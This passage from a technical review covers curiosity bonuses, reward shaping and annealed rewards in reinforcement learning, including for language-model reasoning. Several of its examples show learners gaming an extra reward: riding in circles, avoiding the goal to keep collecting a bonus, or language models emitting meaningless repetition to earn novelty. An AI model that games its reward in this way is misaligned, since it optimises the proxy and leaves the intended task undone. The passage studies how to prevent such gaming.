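Other curiosity rewards depend on prediction error. In the version that Deepak Pathak and colleagues published in 2017, a network predicts features of the next state, and the reward is its squared error. Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation in 2018. As *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes it, one network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers rather than predict the future. The reward is the second network's squared error, which is high for unfamiliar states and falls as that network learns.

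A reward for prediction error may never fade if the environment is noisy. Suppose the next outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 no matter how many times the learner visits. This is called the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined television that shows random pictures. A learner could collect reward indefinitely by watching it.

Caron and colleagues attribute the problem to confusing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and shrinks as the learner collects more. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, and more data doesn't remove it. Random network distillation avoids part of the problem because the numbers it trains a network to reproduce are fully determined by the state. A television with ten pictures would soon become familiar, but one that never repeated a picture could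 still supply unfamiliar states.

A reward for information gain grows with how much an observation teaches the learner about how the environment works. If a coin's bias is unknown, the first few tosses reveal a lot about it. After n tosses, the expected gain from the next one is about 1/(2n) in natural-log units, or 0.005 after 100 tosses, even though the tosses are still just as hard to predict. Caron and colleagues prove that rewards of this kind converge to zero once the learner is certain enough about the environment. They consider this important because a bonus that persists may pull the final policy away from the best one for the task.

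### Curiosity that starts afresh

Some curiosity rewards are designed not to run out. Never Give Up, which DeepMind researchers published in 2020, rewards an agent for reaching states that differ from those in its memory of the current episode (one attempt at the task), and it empties that memory when the next episode begins. It also uses random network distillation to scale the reward over the whole run, but only by a factor of 1 or more, so familiarity from earlier episodes never cancels the reward.

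Counts can be reset in the same way. If a learner enters a room once in each of 100 episodes and β is 1, a count kept throughout training gives a total bonus of 18.6, while a count reset before every episode gives 100. The second reward can more reasonably be called a fixed objective because, although it changes within an episode, every episode poses the same problem.

A curiosity bonus that never fades keeps rewarding detours after the learner has found the way to the goal. Never Give Up therefore trains a family of policies with different weights on curiosity, including one with a weight of zero. That policy can learn from the others' exploration without being rewarded for novelty itself.

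### Novelty bonuses for language models

Since 2025, researchers have added similar bonuses to reinforcement learning for reasoning, mostly to counter the loss of variety that GRPO tends to cause. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) has the most literal version. It counts the number of times, N, that the model has given each final answer to each question, and adds a bonus of 1/√N. Counting answers is feasible because each question has a limited number of plausible ones. To keep the model from simply printing unusual answers, the method blocks the gradient through the answer, so training changes only the reasoning that leads to it.

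Counting whole chains of reasoning is harder. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) sorted responses into cells by their embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) and counted the visits to each cell. Most responses landed in the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts were a poor measure of novelty.

Dai and colleagues instead used a bonus for answers that the model considered improbable, measured by the average of −log p over the words. A cap keeps the bonus below a fixed fraction of the reward for correctness. The bonus favours less familiar answers among the correct ones, and penalises confident answers most among the wrong ones. They compared several schedules for the weight on the bonus, using a 4-billion-parameter model, and scored each schedule by the average percentage of correct answers over four mathematics benchmarks.

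| Weight on the bonus | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Falls linearly | 48.7 |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| Stays high, then drops abruptly | 50.6 |

A constant bonus gave no overall gain. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, it lowered the share that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts from 41.9 to 39.0 per cent, while the abrupt schedule raised it to 48.5 per cent. The abrupt schedule had removed the bonus by the end of training, so its advantage over ordinary GRPO came from the objective used earlier in training. But the comparison covers only one model, and the scores do not include a measure of variation between runs.

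This bonus needed a schedule, but another in the same paper fell without one. PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, trains a second network, called the critic, to predict rewards. Dai and colleagues gave the critic several outputs, trained each on a different sample of the data, and used the disagreement among the outputs as the bonus. This bonus fell steadily during training as similar answers recurred. With 16 outputs, the average score was 48.6, compared with 46.5 for ordinary PPO.

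A raw bonus can fade while its effect on training does not. Zhang and colleagues' method, MERCI, uses the coin-flip estimate but standardises the bonuses within each group of answers, as GRPO does with rewards, and then sets negative values to zero. Raw bonuses of 0.4 and 0.2 for two answers become 1 and −1 when standardised, so only the first answer gets a bonus. If the raw bonuses later fall to 0.04 and 0.02, they still become 1 and −1. The bonus in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* does fade, because the method adds it after standardising the rewards.

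MERCI raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.5 to 42.2 per cent with GRPO, and from 42.2 to 44.9 per cent with DAPO, a GRPO variant that drops the KL penalty and uses clip-higher. To achieve these gains, Zhang and colleagues had to filter out bonuses for meaningless repetition, unnecessary computer code and rare characters. These outputs are a language model's equivalent of the noisy television, except that the model produces the noise itself.

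Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found that a novelty bonus could do harm when they added it directly. They applied random network distillation to a language model's internal activations and gave the bonus only for correct answers. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.1 per cent, compared with 45.6 under DAPO alone. The model also scored lower on tests of general knowledge and other skills than it had before training. The reward for correct mathematics covers only a small part of what the model can do, so it does not correct declines in other skills.

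They then split the same number of training steps between two kinds of model. "Explorers" trained with the bonus, and a "student" learned from the explorers' shortest correct solutions before training on correctness alone. Four rounds of this raised accuracy to 51.8 per cent. Some of the gain came from selecting solutions, since keeping only the shortest correct one for each problem worked better than keeping them all.

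The explorers' reward changes in two ways. The weight on the bonus falls on a schedule, from 0.75 to 0.25 over the four rounds. The bonus itself can also fade within a round as the predictor learns, but every round starts with a new, untrained predictor, so familiar solutions count as novel again. The student's reward stays the same.

### Putting the counts into the state

Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that a count bonus looks like a moving objective only because the policy lacks some of the information that determines the bonus. Their framework, SOFE (Stationary Objectives For Exploration), gives the policy that information.

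Suppose the reward for an action depends on whether the time step is odd or even. One action gives a reward of 1 on odd steps and 0 on even ones, and another does the opposite. A policy whose input doesn't show whether the step is odd or even averages 0.5 per step, however it divides its choices between the two actions. Adding one bit to the state to mark odd and even steps lets the policy get 1 every time, even though the environment is unchanged. With that bit included, the reward is also a fixed function of state and action.

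For a count bonus, the missing information is the table of visit counts. Suppose a learner chooses between two rooms four times and earns 1/√N for each entry, where N is the number of times it has entered that room, including the current entry. If it has the counts, it can alternate between the rooms and earn 1 + 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√2 ≈ 3.41. A policy without counts or memory has to use the same probabilities each time, and the best it can do is choose each room with probability 1/2, which earns 3.27 on average.

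SOFE builds the augmented state by adding the quantities that determine the bonus to the ordinary observation. The computer must be able to update these quantities at each step without any other record of the past. Visit counts qualify because each step adds 1 to a single count. The same construction works for bonuses based on a running mean and variance, and for elliptical bonuses, which replace the table of counts with a matrix recording which combinations of features the learner has encountered. The bonus is then a fixed function of the augmented state, so ordinary results about optimal policies apply. The drawback is that the policy needs a much larger input, which for a maze of 32 by 32 squares includes a count for every square.

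The clearest test used a maze in which reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions and nothing else earned a task reward. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained policies with the task reward alone, with a count bonus, and with the same bonus plus the counts as input. Without a bonus, the policies never reached the goal in training. Two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, came close to the best possible score only when the policy received the counts. The same was true of PPO with a network that had memory, even though such a network could in principle learn to count for itself.

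They also compared SOFE with DeRL, which trains one policy to explore and another to perform the task. The test was DeepSea, a square grid where the learner moves down one row at each step and chooses left or right. It reaches the goal only by going right every time, so random choices succeed about once in a billion attempts on a grid of size 30. The average returns, where about 1 is the maximum, were:

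| Grid size | SOFE with DQN | Best DeRL variant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 14 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 24 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.42 | 0.10 |

SOFE did better on the three larger grids, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.33 for its score at size 30. The advantage also depended on using DQN, an algorithm that learns action values. With PPO or A2C, SOFE never averaged more than 0.13 on the larger grids. The maze is better evidence for the argument about counts, because the runs compared there had the same bonus and differed only in the policy's input.

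In another test, Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave trained policies false counts that marked every square of a maze except one as visited. The policies went to the remaining square. They had learned a rule for using the counts, which still worked when the counts didn't match where the policies had actually been.

### A learner without the counts

Most learners with a curiosity bonus do not receive the visit counts. An outside observer can still write their rewards as one fixed function of state and counts, but the policy cannot use that function to choose actions because it lacks the counts. The same action in the same place earns less and less, and nothing in the policy's observations explains the decline.

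The mismatch also affects learning. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, point out that old bonuses persist in the learner's estimates of how valuable each action is. Suppose an estimate starts at the first bonus of 1 and then moves 1 per cent of the way towards each new bonus. After 100 visits the true bonus is 0.1, but the estimate is still about 0.47. The learner therefore returns to places that are no longer novel, and may get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states. Morere and Ramos instead keep separate estimates for the task reward and the bonus, and combine them only when choosing an action. The designer can then change the weight on curiosity, or set it to zero, without the learner having to relearn the value of the task.

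SOFE's argument shows that a fixed description of the reward exists, and its experiments show that a policy can use the missing inputs well. A policy that never receives those inputs may still follow a compromise that suits none of the stages well. The training process does have this information, because the computer must store the counts to calculate the bonus. The objective can therefore be fixed for training and policy together, even though it keeps shifting relative to what the policy observes.

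How much this description explains also depends on what the state must include. Counts are easy to interpret, and the learner's actions change them predictably, so a policy that receives them can plan for the bonus to fall. For random network distillation, the state would have to include every weight of the predictor. For Dai and colleagues' bonus on improbable answers, it would have to include the policy's own parameters, because they determine which answers are improbable. Bayes-adaptive models, which Caron and colleagues use, instead put the learner's beliefs about the environment into the state. If the state can also include training time, any scheduled loss becomes a fixed function, so being able to describe a run this way is weak evidence that it has a single objective.

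### Adding up the rewards

Even with the counts in the state, a formula for the reward at each step does not fully define an objective, because the designer also has to decide how to add the rewards up. Viteri and colleagues show how much this choice matters in a small invented environment where an alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings.

The learner cannot undo its first action. If it inspects the machine, it finds out at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. If it plays, the display keeps producing random digits and colours with known probabilities, but the learner does not get the answer about the alarm. In both cases it can observe whether the alarm rings.

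Inspection is more informative than playing, because anyone with an inspecting learner's record could simulate the display and produce records with the same statistics as a playing learner's. The reverse is impossible, because after any finite silence the alarm may be about to ring or may never ring. In the worst case, someone with only the playing learner's record can do no better than guess.

The learner observes the display and the alarm alternately, and each observation has a label from 0 to 3. A silent alarm and a display that is off both have the label 0. The learner earns a bonus of 1 divided by the square root of the label's pseudo-count. After inspecting, it observes at most two labels other than 0, so it earns at most 2√H + 2 over H steps. If it plays, it can keep the display on labels 2 and 3 and earn at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. Over 64 steps, it can therefore earn at most 18 by inspecting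 and at least 18.3 by playing. Over 10,000 steps, these figures are 202 and 279. For any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips inspecting, which is the informative action.

Without a horizon, this preference disappears. Every policy collects a total between √H and 4√H over H steps, so as H grows, every policy's total goes to infinity and its average per step falls to zero. Neither limit ranks any policy above another, even though playing is better at every long horizon. Similarly, a vanishing entropy bonus can select one policy among many that are equally good without it.

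The same thing happens with a reward that favours the informative action. Rewarding information gain makes inspection the best choice at every finite horizon and every discount factor below 1, but over unlimited time every policy gains the same expected total of 2 bits. A reward for surprising observations instead makes every optimal policy skip inspection at every discount factor, which is an exact form of the noisy-TV problem. Viteri and colleagues note that these results describe the best policies under each objective and do not predict what a learning algorithm would find.

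They conclude that the rules for adding up rewards "are part of each objective". The single state from the start shows why this matters for a fading bonus. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying there forever is worth about 4.5 at the first visit, 0.96 at the hundredth and 0.10 at the ten-thousandth, so the incentive to stay fades. Without discounting, the remaining rewards add up to infinity no matter how many the learner has already collected.

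The order of operations also matters. Over 100 steps with an uncertainty of 1 each, adding the bonuses gives 100. MERCI follows a theory in which variances add and the square root is taken last, which gives 10. Both methods treat a single step identically, but adding the bonuses favours long chains of reasoning much more strongly. Specifying the objective of a run with a curiosity reward therefore requires the bonus formula, the horizon, the discount factor, the way the bonuses are combined, and whether the counts carry over from one episode to the next.

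## When does a temporary extra reward leave the task unchanged?

Reward shaping can guide a learner that would rarely earn the task reward by chance, but the learner may pursue the extra reward instead of the task. In a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, a program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal earned a reward for making progress toward it. The program learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly.

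An extra reward can be harmless because the amounts it adds over time cancel out, so that every policy gains or loses the same total. Such a reward could stay on forever without changing which policy is best. Designers can also make an extra reward harmless by switching it off before training ends. While the reward is on, the learner faces a different task, so any guarantee applies only once it is gone.

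### Payments that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of reward that cancels. The designers give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher closer to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the learner receives the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. This is called potential-based shaping. Suppose that γ is 0.9, the starting state has a potential of 2, and every episode ends after three steps in a state with a potential of 0. One route passes through states with potentials of 5 and 3, and another through states with potentials of 1 and 4.

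| Step | Payment via 5 and 3 | Discounted | Payment via 1 and 4 | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.50 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | −1.10 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −2.3 | −2.07 | 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6 | 2.34 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | −2.43 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −3.24 |
| Total | | −2 | | −2 |

Both totals equal minus the potential of the starting state. To see why, write the discounted payments in a row:

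[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The learner loses on leaving a state whatever it gained by arriving there, so the sum telescopes, leaving only the first and last potentials. The last term is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the last term to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. If an episode ends in a state with a nonzero potential, the learner may come to prefer endings with a high potential. Designers who let a network learn the potential therefore have to set it to zero at final states themselves, as Bahrpeyma points out.

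The cancellation applies to all policies. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the average potential of the starting state. The reward at each step changes, but the ranking of policies does not, so the objective stays the same by the ranking test. The paper proves a similar result for learning with an entropy bonus, where shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount and so leaves the softmax policy unchanged.

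The agent no longer gains by riding in circles. In the example, a move from potential 2 to potential 5 adds 2.5 to the reward, and the move back subtracts 3.2. After discounting, the round trip totals −0.38, the same as standing still for two steps. If the agent instead received 3 for the progress and no penalty for going back, it would gain reward on every lap.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other form of extra reward may lead to a worse policy. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular task, but its formula alone cannot guarantee this.

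Some learners can get the effect of shaping without any extra reward if they start with different value estimates. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives only the task reward but uses the potentials as its initial estimates of the actions' values. Suppose both move from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 5, earn no task reward, use a discount factor of 0.9, and correct their estimates by half the error. The shaped learner starts with estimates of 0 and receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, so its error is 2.5 and its estimate rises to 1.25. The other learner starts at 2 and has a target of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its error is also 2.5 and its estimate rises to 3.25. Their estimates for a state's actions always differ by that state's potential, here 2, so they behave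 identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state.

Shaping does not necessarily speed up learning. Bahrpeyma cites work in which potential-based shaping substantially hurt performance. In other experiments, adding a constant to the potential changed how well a deep network learned, although in theory it should make no difference.

### Potentials that change during training

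The early proofs assumed that a state's potential never changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed this assumption. If Φₖ is the potential at step k, the extra reward becomes γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s). The potential added when the learner enters a state is the same one subtracted when it leaves, so the sum of these rewards still telescopes, now to −Φ₀(s₀).

A schedule that fades the shaping reward has to preserve this pairing. Suppose the weights at the three successive steps in the example are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the designers multiply the potentials by these weights, both routes still total −2. If they instead multiply each step's shaping reward by the current weight, the totals become 0.86 and −0.74, and the learner has a reason to prefer the first route. On that route, the bonus for reaching the state with potential 5 counts in full, but the penalty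 for leaving it is halved. Real schedules change much more slowly, so the error in any one episode is smaller. It disappears if the weight changes only between episodes and each episode ends at a potential of zero.

Many algorithms save past steps and learn from them again later, which creates a similar problem. If the algorithm updates the arrival potential of a saved step but not the departure potential, the two no longer match and the guarantee fails. If it recomputes both from the current potential, the extra rewards cancel again. Bahrpeyma describes the learner in that case as solving a sequence of shaped problems, each with its own fixed potential.

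Bahrpeyma also cautions against overinterpreting Devlin and Kudenko's theorem. When the potential changes over time, the shaping reward is not a fixed function of the environment's states, so the theorem applies to an augmented problem whose states are pairs of a state and a time. If the potential changes on a fixed schedule, one can usually check what the theorem implies for the original problem. The same may hold if the potential depends on a summary such as visit counts, if one explicitly assumes that the summary contains everything relevant. If it depends on the network's parameters or the contents of its memory, the augmented state must include those too. A result about that very large, learner-specific problem does not imply that the best policy in the original environment is unchanged.

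A learner that doesn't keep separate estimates for each time can misrank actions, even when the potential depends only on a clock. Suppose two actions in a state are both worth 10. The learner last updated its estimate for the first when the state's potential was 5, and for the second when it was 1. The estimates are then 10 − 5 = 5 and 10 − 1 = 9, so the learner prefers the second action until it tries the first again. With separate estimates for each time, it would not compare these two numbers.

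In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning arbitrary advice into a potential that the learner estimates during training, with a separate potential for each action in each state. They argued that the best policy would not change if all these potentials started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this was wrong. Shaping subtracts an action's current potential, not its initial one, from its value, and the potential can differ between actions. If a good action is worth 1 and a bad but recommended one is worth 0.3, a potential of −1 on the bad action makes it look worth 1.3.

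Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw using a four-square grid and advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. The learner did not settle on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Adding the current potential back when the learner chose an action fixed this, but then good advice slowed learning.

### When the state includes everything learned so far

The augmented state can also include the learner's whole history. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) illustrates this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating gives a reward of 21 per step. There is a 10 per cent chance that a nearby bush gives 150 per step, and otherwise it gives nothing. Each move between the plants reduces the reward by 5. With a discount factor of 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, and moving to the bush for good is worth 280 on average. Trying the bush and returning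 if it is empty is worth about 600, but this plan requires the caterpillar to act on what it finds.

In a Bayes-adaptive decision process, the state is the current situation plus every observation, action and reward so far. The learner starts with a probability for each environment it might be in and updates these probabilities from the history. A learning algorithm is then a policy, because it is a rule for choosing the next action given the history. The best policy collects the most reward on average over the learner's whole life, including the time spent learning.

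Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a state in this larger problem into two parts. The first is the value of the current situation to a learner that has found out nothing, and the second is the value added by the information gathered so far. A noisy television adds nothing to the second part, because its pictures do not help the learner get more reward later.

Lidayan and colleagues then define a potential φ over histories and pay γφ(new history) − φ(old history) at each step. The payments again telescope to minus the potential of the initial history, so the best learning algorithm is the same with or without them. The researchers also proved that no other form of payment can guarantee this in every Bayes-adaptive problem. Because the potential can depend on anything in the history, designers can turn almost any bonus into one. SOFE enlarged the state in a similar way, but to give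 the policy access to its visit counts rather than to make the payments cancel.

This theorem applies to meta-reinforcement learning, where an outer training process improves a learning algorithm. Lidayan and colleagues tested it on a game with two slot-machine arms, one paying out 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. A recurrent network had ten pulls to find and exploit the better arm before moving to a new pair. Without shaping, the networks initially spent too many pulls trying both arms, and the outer process only gradually corrected this.

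The potential in this test was the number of times the network had pulled the first arm that gave a reward, set to zero after the tenth pull. With this potential, the networks learned to exploit a good arm sooner and still reached the best strategy. When Lidayan and colleagues gave the same number directly as a bonus, the networks learned a worse strategy. If the poor arm happened to give a reward first, the network kept pulling it because each further pull increased the bonus.

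Ordinary reinforcement learning needs more conditions because designers judge a policy on a single episode, but the history continues from one episode to the next, so the potential does not return to zero. An episode's bonuses then add up to the discounted potential at its end, which the policy can influence, minus the potential at its start. PBIM, an earlier method for making curiosity bonuses safe, cancels the whole bonus at the last step of the episode. Lidayan and colleagues object that what the learner has discovered does not lose its value when an episode ends.

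The theorem instead requires that the potential never falls and stays below some upper limit. Such a potential must eventually level off. Once it can rise only by a small amount, shaping can give the policy that training chooses an advantage of at most that amount. So for any tolerance, there is a point in training after which the policy that maximises the shaped return earns a task return within that tolerance of the best possible. The proof assumes episodes of equal length. If an episode can end early, the learner must receive the remaining shaping rewards at the last step. The theorem does not establish when in training this tolerance is reached, or guarantee that training will find the maximising policy.

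The extra reward need not fade to zero, as a task with 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, shows. The potential is the number of different levers tried so far, and γ is 0.9. Once the learner has tried them all, the extra reward for every pull is 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10, so it no longer favours any lever. In the experiment, this learner tried more levers than one without shaping and then settled on the right one. A learner with a bonus for varied pulls kept switching between the right lever and others.

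The larger test used Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. The learner loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues trained it with PPO and three kinds of extra reward, with ten runs of each:

| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the bottom of the valley, paid at every step | Climbed higher early on, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
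| The same distance, used as a potential over states | Best policy unchanged, but no faster learning |
| Greatest distance so far, smoothed, used as a potential over histories | Explored further and reached the goal sooner, without learning to avoid it |

The potential over states may have failed to help because it penalized the car each time it rolled back down, which the car must do to gain momentum. The greatest distance reached so far never decreases, so using it instead adds no penalty for rolling back. That distance is at most the width of the track.

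Bonuses that go up and down, such as prediction error, do not meet these conditions directly. Lidayan and colleagues rebuilt such a bonus as the sum of two potentials, one for unfamiliar states and one for the best accuracy the learner's model had reached on a fixed set of examples. In a small noisy-TV problem, the original bonus led the learner to watch the television forever when its weight was high enough. The rebuilt bonus helped the learner find the real reward sooner, since watching random pictures cannot keep improving the model's accuracy on a fixed set.

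### Advice that fades to zero

Behboudian and colleagues proposed an algorithm that withdraws the advice instead of trying to make it cancel. Policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, keeps separate estimates for the task reward and the advice. To choose an action, the learner adds the two, with the advice multiplied by a weight ξ. The weight starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so with C = 50 the advice has no influence after 50 episodes.

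For example, suppose the task estimates for two actions are 1 and 0.3, and the advice estimates are 0 and 1. At ξ = 1, the totals are 1 and 1.3, so the learner prefers the second action. The totals are equal at ξ = 0.7, and below that the learner prefers the first.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES as shrinking the shaping rewards, but the original algorithm has no shaping rewards. The learner updates its task estimates from the task reward alone throughout, and the schedule changes only how it chooses actions. The advice can still affect these estimates because it influences which actions the learner tries.

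In the four-square grid, PIES found the shortest route with bad advice and learned faster with good advice. It also learned faster than an unadvised learner in a 20-by-20 grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart. But Behboudian and colleagues chose the speed of the decay in the four-square grid to suit the advice, with C = 5 for the bad advice and C = 50 for the good. Someone who does not know how good the advice is cannot tune the schedule this way, and risks prolonging the harm from bad advice with a slow decay or wasting good advice with a fast one.

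### From walking to winning

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, put the reward itself on a schedule. They trained simulated humanoid and four-legged bodies to compete in pairs. In sumo, each tries to knock the other over or push it out of the ring. In another game, one kicks a ball at a goal that the other defends. The reward is generally +1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss. A body that moves at random can hardly stand, let alone win, so at first this reward gives the learner almost nothing to learn from.

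Bansal and colleagues therefore added a dense reward, one that pays at every step, for basic skills such as standing and moving forward. The reward at step t was

αₜ × dense reward + (1 − αₜ) × result of the match,

where the result counts only at the last step of the match. The weight α fell linearly to zero over 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 in the kicking game. The dense reward was typically active for only 10 to 15 per cent of the run, and after that only the result counted.

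For comparison, they trained other players on the sum of both rewards throughout. They then matched these players against the annealed ones at various stages of training, averaging the results over 800 games each time. In the kicking game, they tested the annealed player as both kicker and defender. The players whose dense reward had gone to zero won by a clear margin in both games.

The players that kept the dense reward learned to earn it. In sumo, they stood up and moved towards the centre of the ring but did little else. The defender learned to stay on its feet without defending. The kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, which a defender from an annealed run could easily stop. These players also needed more experience to learn.

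The size of the reward helps to explain this. A humanoid in the sumo game gets 5 points per step for staying upright, minus its distance from the centre and small penalties for effort and impacts. Ignoring those deductions and any discounting, staying upright for 200 steps gives as many points as a win. The reward also isn't potential-based, so the amounts given at each step don't cancel.

The two kinds of run ended on different objectives, so the experiment shows that it can matter whether a dense reward is still active at the end of training. It does not show whether the early dense reward had a lasting effect on the annealed players. Testing that would require comparing them with players trained on match results alone, and Bansal and colleagues found that such players failed to start learning. They argue that the more complex skills came from the competition, since the dense reward was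 not given for ducking, blocking or feinting.

### What does switching off guarantee?

If the weight on an extra reward falls to zero, the final objective is exactly the task reward, whatever form the extra reward took and however bad it was. This holds only if training continues until the weight reaches zero, whereas an extra reward that cancels out is harmless whenever training stops.

A temporary bonus can still affect the policy after it ends. In the earlier example of three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, suppose that a bonus for the second action has brought their probabilities to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Once the bonus is gone, plain policy gradient raises the second-best action's logit about seven times as fast as the best action's, because the policy chooses it so much more often, so the probability of the best action falls further at first. Mei and colleagues proved that the learner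 would eventually recover with exact gradients, but a real run may stop long before then.

Similarly, PIES's convergence to the best policy depends on the learner continuing to try every action often enough for its task estimates to become accurate. If bad advice keeps the learner away from part of the environment, and the learner has stopped exploring by the time the advice ends, its estimates for that part may stay wrong.

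The final objective may also allow several different policies. Bansal and colleagues saw somewhat different styles of play in runs that differed only in their random seeds. In one sumo run, a player learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. The opponents came from earlier stages of training, so the best way to win kept changing even after the reward formula was fixed. A temporary reward could lead a run towards a particular style, and its effects on the network's weights could also remain after the reward ends.

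## Do earlier objectives leave traces in the trained network?

An objective that is no longer used can affect the final network only through the parameters it left behind. The size of this effect depends on how tightly the last objective constrains the final parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and the last objective is ½(x + y − 1)². This loss is zero on the line x + y = 1. Its slopes in x and y are always equal, so gradient descent changes both parameters by the same amount, and from (0, 0) it leads to (0.5, 0.5).

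If training instead begins with a stage that minimises ½(x − 1)², that stage moves x to 1 and leaves y at 0. When the last objective begins, x + y is already 1 and both slopes are zero, so the model stays at (1, 0). The two runs have the same last objective and both end with zero loss, but they reach different solutions. This is an example of path dependence, in which the order or history of objectives affects the final network even when the last objective is the same.

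The difference can affect predictions on new inputs. Suppose the model's prediction is x times one input plus y times another, and the last stage has a single training example, with both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 1. Both models predict 1. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, one model predicts 0.5 and the other predicts 1. Further training on the same example would never make these predictions match.

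The trace remains here because the last loss doesn't depend on x − y. Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters, would remove it. Adding (λ/2)(x² + y²) to the loss leaves only one minimum, where x = y, and each step multiplies x − y by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If ηλ is 0.0001, the difference halves about every 6,900 steps. A trace can persist because the last objective allows several solutions, or because training stops before it reaches the only one. In a large network it is often hard to tell which of these is the cause.

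### Swapping two training steps

The order of objectives matters even for single gradient steps. Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, uses a general rule for how much. Let A and B be two sources of training data, with gradients g_A and g_B at the starting parameters θ. Let H_A and H_B be the tables of second derivatives, called Hessians, which describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move. A step on A with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηg_A, which changes the gradient for B to about g_B − ηH_B g_A. The two orders therefore lead to:

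- A, then B: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_B g_A
- B, then A: θ − ηg_A − ηg_B + η²H_A g_B

The terms in η cancel, so the difference is η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), up to errors of order η³. The expression in parentheses is a Lie bracket, which measures how much the order of two small movements affects the result.

We can check the rule on two parabolas, the squared errors for targets of 1 and 3. At x = 0 their slopes are −2 and −6, and both second derivatives are 2. The bracket is 2 × (−2) − 2 × (−6) = 8, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the rule predicts a difference of 0.08. A step on the first parabola moves x to 0.2, and a step on the second then moves it to 0.76. In the other order, x goes to 0.6 and then to 0.68. The results differ by exactly 0.08, because the slopes of a parabola change at a constant rate.

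Those two losses conflict, but order can also matter when losses don't. The losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + y − 1)² are both zero at (1, 0). Starting from (0, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step on each leads to (0.19, 0.09) if the first loss comes first and to (0.19, 0.10) if it comes second.

Sweeney tested whether such a difference is detectable in four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model took one plain gradient step on each of two kinds of text, such as computer code and legal documents, in both orders. Sweeney then compared the difference between the two resulting models with the bracket, and used the sign of the match to decide which order had produced which model. This method was right in 66 of 72 cases (92 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing), and in every case for the two larger models.

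The test requires the original model, both text sources and both trained models. With only one of the trained models, the results were no better than chance for three of the four language models. So the method cannot recover an arbitrary network's training history.

The order mainly affected a small part of the vocabulary. For code and legal text, 9 of the 20 most affected tokens were digits, perhaps because the two kinds of text use numbers differently. In a 4-billion-parameter model, Sweeney reduced the training weight of the ten tokens with the largest predicted share of the effect. This reduced the gap in held-out loss between the two orders by a median of 32 per cent. Doing the same to equally common tokens with a predicted share near zero made almost no difference.

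The trace faded quickly in a separate set of 20 runs, in which Sweeney gave both models 16 further updates on the same text from a third source. In 18 of the runs, the difference between the models initially pointed along the bracket. The median fraction of that component remaining was 27 per cent after 4 updates, 14 per cent after 8 and 7 per cent after 16. The component changed sign in some runs, including both runs with code and legal text. Sweeney measured only one direction in parameter space, so the models may have continued to differ in others. The experiment also covers only single steps, and a whole training stage can move a network much further than the formula covers.

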